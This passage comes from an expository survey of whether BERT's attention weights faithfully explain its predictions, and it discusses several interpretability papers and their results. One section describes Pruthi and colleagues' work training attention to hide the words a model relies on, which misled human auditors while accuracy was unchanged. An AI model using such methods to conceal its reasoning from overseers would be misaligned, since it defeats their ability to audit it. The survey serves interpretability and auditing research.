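The first term is half the total absolute difference between the two networks' predicted probabilities, and the second rewards distance between their attention weights. The next table gives F1 scores and the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of attention weights, which cannot exceed 0.69.

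| Task | Learned weights | Equal weights | Second network | Divergence of its weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.51 |
| whole film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.41 |
| diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.41 |
| anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.48 |

Networks can predict equally well with quite different attention weights, but except on the single-sentence task, the weights can't differ as much as Jain and Wallace's search suggested. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped two news tasks because equal weights did almost as well as learned ones, and they called the single-sentence task borderline.

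They also gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On whole film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a second network trained to produce different ones. They conclude that the original weights contain real information about which words matter. I think that is right, but a weight can mark an informative word even if the original network didn't use it that way. The second network may also have moved information to other positions before attending to them. Its weights would then be a poor guide to which words matter, even though they correctly show which vectors it averaged.

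Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They also conclude that their own results should make people hesitate to treat attention as the only faithful explanation.

#### What carries over to BERT

The objection about mixing applies at least as strongly to BERT, because eleven layers mix information across the words before the last layer's [CLS] row draws on them. Alternative attention weights also exist in BERT, and for inputs of more than 65 tokens, some of them leave a head's output exactly unchanged.

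The experiments with replaced weights apply less well to BERT. In the recurrent network, everything the classifier receives passes through one set of attention weights, but in BERT the residual connection also carries forward what [CLS] had collected by layer 11. Replacing the [CLS] row in the last layer could therefore leave the label unchanged because that layer contributed little, which would not show whether attention in the earlier layers affected the label.

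Wiegreffe and Pinter's first check is more useful here. The [CLS] row in the last layer is at best a borderline case under that check on SST-2, because Budhraja and colleagues' BERT lost only about a point of accuracy without any heads in that layer.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides of the debate over whether attention is an explanation rely mainly on experiments, and that neither has definitive theoretical support. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention are mistaken. They isolate the part of the attention weights that affects the output, which they call efficient attention, and report that it is necessary and sufficient for predicting the output in tasks that depend on context. Unlike the effective attention described earlier, its weights still sum to 1. Even so, the weights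 in late layers belong to positions rather than words.

### Training attention to hide or highlight words

The alternative weights in these experiments were a by-product of a search for difference. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, instead trained models to hide particular words, such as "she" and "Mr." in a model that classifies people's biographies. They added a penalty to the training error:

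$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in \text{hidden}} \alpha_i\Big).$$

In the invented head for "great film", [CLS] gives "great" a weight of 0.46. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty for hiding "great" would start at $-\log 0.54 = 0.62$ and drop to 0.01 once the word's weight had fallen to 0.01.

They applied this to the attention of [CLS] in BERT-base, averaging the penalty over heads. They also blocked attention between hidden words and other words in every layer, and stopped all words from attending to [CLS]. This prevented the hidden words from passing their content to [CLS] through their neighbours. The table shows accuracy and the share of [CLS] attention on the hidden words, both in per cent.

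| Task | Hidden words | Accuracy without them | Normal attention | Normal accuracy | Attention after penalty | Accuracy after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| surgeon or other physician | gender words | 95.0 | 13.9 | 97.2 | 0.01 | 97.2 |
| gender of a biography's subject | gender words | 72.8 | 80.8 | 100 | under 0.001 | 99.9 |
| sentiment of a review | the whole review | 50.4 | 59.0 | 90.8 | under 0.01 | 90.9 |
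| university admission | ranks and percentiles | 68.2 | 2.6 | 74.7 | under 0.1 | 76.2 |

The most striking result comes from the sentiment task, where each input combines a film review with an unrelated opening sentence from Wikipedia. Without the review, BERT can only guess. After training with the penalty, the review receives less than 0.01% of [CLS]'s attention, yet accuracy is still 90.9%. An auditor is no better off when the penalty applies to the most attentive head instead of the average. That head's attention to the review fell from 96.2% to under 0.01%, with 90.7% accuracy.

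Pruthi and colleagues don't explain how BERT does this. With the other routes blocked, there seem to be two possibilities. If the penalty covers only the last layer, [CLS] can collect the review's content in earlier layers and keep it through the residual connection. If the penalty covers all layers, the review's value vectors would have to be thousands of times longer to make up for the tiny weights. The paper's simplest model did lengthen the vectors of hidden words, but such an extreme increase seems unlikely in BERT.

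They also showed three graduate students explanations for the surgeon task, this time from a recurrent network. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original attention and 0% when they saw the manipulated attention, although the network still relied on gender. They rated the manipulated explanations almost as trustworthy as the originals, at 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00. Three students are a very small sample, but they agreed almost perfectly.

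A low attention weight on a word therefore can't rule out that the model used the word, unless one knows how the model was trained. This doesn't mean that attention is misleading in a model trained normally.

Training can also push attention towards the words people expect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to recognise biased news sentences in which experts had marked the biased words. In some models they added a penalty for differences between the last [CLS] attention row and the experts' marks. Classification improved slightly in some of these models and worsened slightly in others. Plausibility is therefore a weak sign of faithfulness, since the penalty may make an explanation agree with experts while barely changing the model's predictions.

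A separate experiment measured faithfulness by masking the highlighted words, restoring the outputs of a few heads from the unmasked sentence, and checking how much of the prediction was recovered. The recovery varied widely between models, and model size alone didn't explain the differences. This test measures whether a few heads carry the information, but not whether the highlighted words are the ones the model used. It also replaces the model's own classifier with a new one trained on the [CLS] vector.

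### Showing people the [CLS] row

The simplest way to turn the [CLS] row into an explanation is to average it over the last layer's heads and colour each word by its weight. Bhan, Achache and colleagues call this method CLS-A in *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol* (2023). They tested it with DistilBERT, which has six layers, by asking people to classify texts with some words highlighted in blue, darker for higher scores.

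Each participant classified 100 texts. One group judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and two other groups chose between two film genres. For each text, the colours came from one of four sources, chosen at random: CLS-A, LIME, SHAP or random numbers. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's predictions for many altered copies of a text, while SHAP divides the prediction among the words by a rule from game theory.

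| Experiment | Measure | CLS-A | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, sentiment | seconds per text | 10.52 | 10.83 | 10.74 | 11.21 |
| | correct answers (%) | 96.1 | 96.4 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| 2, genre | seconds per text | 9.13 | 8.72 | 8.74 | 8.79 |
| | correct answers (%) | 80.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 79.9 |
| 3, genre | seconds per text | 10.85 | 11.25 | 11.66 | 12.28 |
| | correct answers (%) | 85.9 | 84.9 | 80.0 | 83.0 |

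People were significantly faster with CLS-A than with random colours in experiments 1 and 3. In experiment 2 they were slightly slower, and no method differed significantly from random. Bhan and colleagues conclude that CLS-A helps about as much as LIME and SHAP and beats random colours, which is fair for two of the three experiments. CLS-A needs far less computation than LIME or SHAP. The size of the study is unclear, because the paper gives 50, 25 and 25 participants in one place and twice as many in another.

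Random colours may also be too weak a baseline. Colouring "the" dark blue could distract readers, so some of the advantage may come from the random colours slowing people down. A comparison with uncoloured text would show whether it does.

More importantly, explanations do well in the experiment if they help a human reader find the right answer. The experiment included only texts the model had classified correctly. For the classifier that relies on "film", a faithful explanation would colour "film", which wouldn't help readers. An unfaithful explanation that coloured "great" would do well.

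Bhan and colleagues also report that people answered faster when the model was more confident, and infer that confident predictions come with better explanations. A simpler explanation is that a clearly positive review is easy for both the model and the reader, regardless of the colours.

### Learning which words people would mark

*Learning to Explain* trains a network called ExpNet to produce explanations that agree with people's, without changing BERT. ExpNet takes the 24 last-layer attention weights between a word and [CLS], passes them through 16 hidden units and outputs the probability that a person would mark the word as important. It is trained on two tasks and tested on a third, so its training data includes no marked words from the task on which it is scored.

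The third task, besides SST-2 and CoLA, uses HateXplain, a collection of social media posts in which people marked the words that made a post hateful or offensive. The F1 scores measure agreement with the marked words.

| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| best of 13 alternatives | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| average last-layer attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
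| rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |

ExpNet scores highest on every task, but part of its lead comes from how many words each method had to mark. ExpNet marks every word whose probability exceeds 0.5, while the alternatives had to mark a fixed number, which was 15 for CoLA. CoLA's sentences are so short that the alternatives usually marked almost every word. They found 88% to 100% of the important words, but with a precision of only about 21%. Marking every word would score about 0.35, so the CoLA results are hardly a test of the alternatives.

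On SST-2 the difference is reversed. The best alternative marked three words per text, and 39% of its marks were right. ExpNet marked almost three times as many words, and only 29% were right, but it found 66% of the important words, compared with 32% for the alternative. ExpNet also ranks first on SST-2 by a measure that uses only the ranking of the words and so doesn't depend on how many a method marks. On CoLA and HateXplain, some gradient-based methods rank the words slightly better.

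Raw attention and rollout look weak even compared with marking words at random, which scored 0.258 on SST-2, almost twice rollout's score. The paper reports random-marking scores of 0.387 on CoLA and 0.293 on HateXplain. These two figures are probably swapped, judging by the precision reported for each, but either way random marking beats both attention methods on one of the two tasks.

#### Agreement without influence

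One comparison in the paper separates plausibility from faithfulness very clearly. The researchers retrained ExpNet with only one direction of attention at a time.

| Weights used | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| from [CLS] to the word | 0.397 | 0.391 | 0.484 |
| from the word to [CLS] | 0.269 | 0.384 | 0.503 |
| both | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

The highest score on HateXplain comes from the words' attention to [CLS]. In the last layer these weights cannot affect the label, although the paper suggests that offensive words directly influence the classification through them. Offensive words probably have an attention pattern that ExpNet learns to recognise. This makes ExpNet useful for detecting words people would mark, but it doesn't explain how BERT chose the label.

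The word annotations also have limits. People marked the words in HateXplain, but the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked those in the training texts for SST-2 and CoLA. According to the main text, two people annotated the test sets independently, but according to the appendix, they checked a sample of machine-written annotations. ExpNet's training and the evaluation both use only texts that BERT classified correctly. Explanations are perhaps most useful when BERT is wrong, but in those cases the words that justify the correct label may have had little to do with BERT's answer.

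### Filtering explanations by type of head

If some heads have recognisable functions, following only those heads might improve an explanation. Song, Cui and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information*, using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the predicted label's score back through the network, layer by layer. Each part receives a share in proportion to what it contributed, so the total stays the same. If "great" contributed 3 of a unit's 5 points and "film" contributed 2, a relevance of 1 would split into 0.6 for "great" and 0.4 for "film".

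Song and colleagues let relevance pass back only through the positional and syntactic heads of BERT-base. Their definitions of these heads were similar to those of Voita and colleagues, but they required a positional head to favour the same relative position 80% of the time instead of 90%. They then masked the highest-ranked words and used the average drop in the predicted label's probability as the score, so higher scores are better.

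| Explanation | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | MNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rollout | 0.337 | 0.334 | 0.244 | 0.137 | 0.437 |
| average last-layer attention | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.376 | 0.135 | 0.447 |
| relevance through all heads | 0.423 | 0.384 | 0.404 | 0.144 | 0.447 |
| relevance through random heads | 0.432 | 0.387 | 0.426 | 0.142 | 0.448 |
| relevance through syntactic and positional heads | 0.438 | 0.392 | 0.434 | 0.148 | 0.451 |

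IMDB and Yelp are collections of longer reviews. The filter improves the scores on every task, but on SST-2 and Yelp a random choice of the same number of heads gives well over half the improvement. Scores for different random choices on SST-2 have a standard deviation of 0.005, so about one in nine would do as well as the selected heads. On MNLI and QQP, the selected heads' lead over random heads is larger relative to the random variation, but it is only 0.006 and 0.003.

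It also doesn't seem to matter which of the two kinds of head the filter keeps. On SST-2, the score is still 0.438 without the positional heads and 0.437 without the syntactic ones. *Learning to Explain* included this method among its alternatives and got the same scores with and without the filter on all three of its tasks.

The filter changes only the explanation, and BERT still uses all its heads to make the prediction, so these results don't show that syntactic and positional heads drive the label. If filtering out heads at random helps too, the benefit probably comes mostly from passing relevance through fewer heads. Testing whether the selected heads drive the label would require disabling them in BERT itself.

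### Relevance for positions

Relevance propagation usually assigns all the relevance to the words. But BERT's starting vector for each token also contains a learned vector for its position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that methods which ignore the position vectors lose part of the relevance. They divide it in proportion to the two parts:

$$R(P_i) = P_i\, \frac{R(z_i)}{P_i + E_i + \epsilon},$$

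where $E_i$ is the word's vector, $P_i$ the position's vector, $R(z_i)$ the relevance that reaches their sum, and $\epsilon$ a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one entry of the sum has a relevance of 0.4 and consists of 0.6 from the word and 0.2 from the position, the position gets 0.1 and the word 0.3.

They tested the idea on image classifiers and on LLaMA models, which need a different rule because they encode position by rotating queries and keys in every layer. For LLaMA-2 7B fine-tuned on film reviews, on a test that masks words in order of relevance, the standard method scored 0.779, the relevance of positions alone scored 0.771, and the two combined scored 0.796.

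Positions alone do almost as well, which is surprising. Each position score belongs to the word at that position, so a position can score highly because its word is important. For example, if a head attends strongly to "great", relevance passes back through the query and key that produced this attention weight, and both depend on position. The result therefore doesn't mean that the sentiment depends mainly on word order. Bakish and colleagues also didn't test BERT, and their result for rotated queries and keys may not hold for BERT, which adds position vectors only once, at the input.

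### Why word-deletion tests can mislead

Jain and Wallace, Song and colleagues, and Bakish and colleagues all use tests that remove or mask words. Such tests usually measure comprehensiveness or sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted label's probability after removing the words ranked highest. Sufficiency, as *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) defines it, is the drop after keeping only those words. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for "great film", 0.60 for "film" alone and 0.93 for "great" alone. An explanation that ranks "great" first then has a high comprehensiveness of 0.35 and a low sufficiency of 0.02, both of which count in its favour.

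"Film" alone is not a normal review. If the probability falls, the model may have lost the word it relied on, or it may be reacting to text unlike its training data. Replacing a word with BERT's mask token instead of deleting it has the same problem, because the mask token doesn't occur in ordinary fine-tuning.

Redundant words cause the opposite error, as redundant heads do when researchers remove heads. If either adjective in "a great, wonderful film" is enough for a confident prediction, removing "great" barely changes the prediction, and the test wrongly counts against an explanation that highlights that word.

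One could also remove the words from the training texts and retrain the model, so that it learns to handle the gaps. But *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that the result describes a different model from the one in use. The retrained model can also learn to rely on "wonderful" once "great" is gone, so a small loss of accuracy could mean either that the explanation was wrong or that the data contained the same information twice.

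*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) proposes a gentler test that removes parts of every word's vector. To test sufficiency, it keeps each entry with a probability equal to the word's importance. In a vector with 768 entries, a word with an importance of 0.9 would keep about 691, and a word with an importance of 0.1 would keep about 77. No word disappears completely, but the model has also had little training on vectors missing nine tenths of their entries.

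*Learning to Explain* cites problems of this kind as a reason to prefer human judgements, but human judgements cannot reveal that a classifier relies on "film". *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) has no correct explanation to use as a reference, so it compares how several methods explain the same prediction. However, methods that agree can share the same error.

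It is better to build a task in which the decisive words are known in advance, as Pruthi and colleagues did. Their figures for BERT without the penalty can therefore also be used to test ordinary [CLS] attention. In the biographies labelled by gender, the gender words made up 7.6% of the text and received 80.8% of the attention. In the sentiment task, the review made up 45.5% of the text and received 59.0% of the attention, while the remaining 41% went to special tokens and a sentence irrelevant to the label. Attention picked out the decisive words much better when they were a few pronouns than when they were the whole review.
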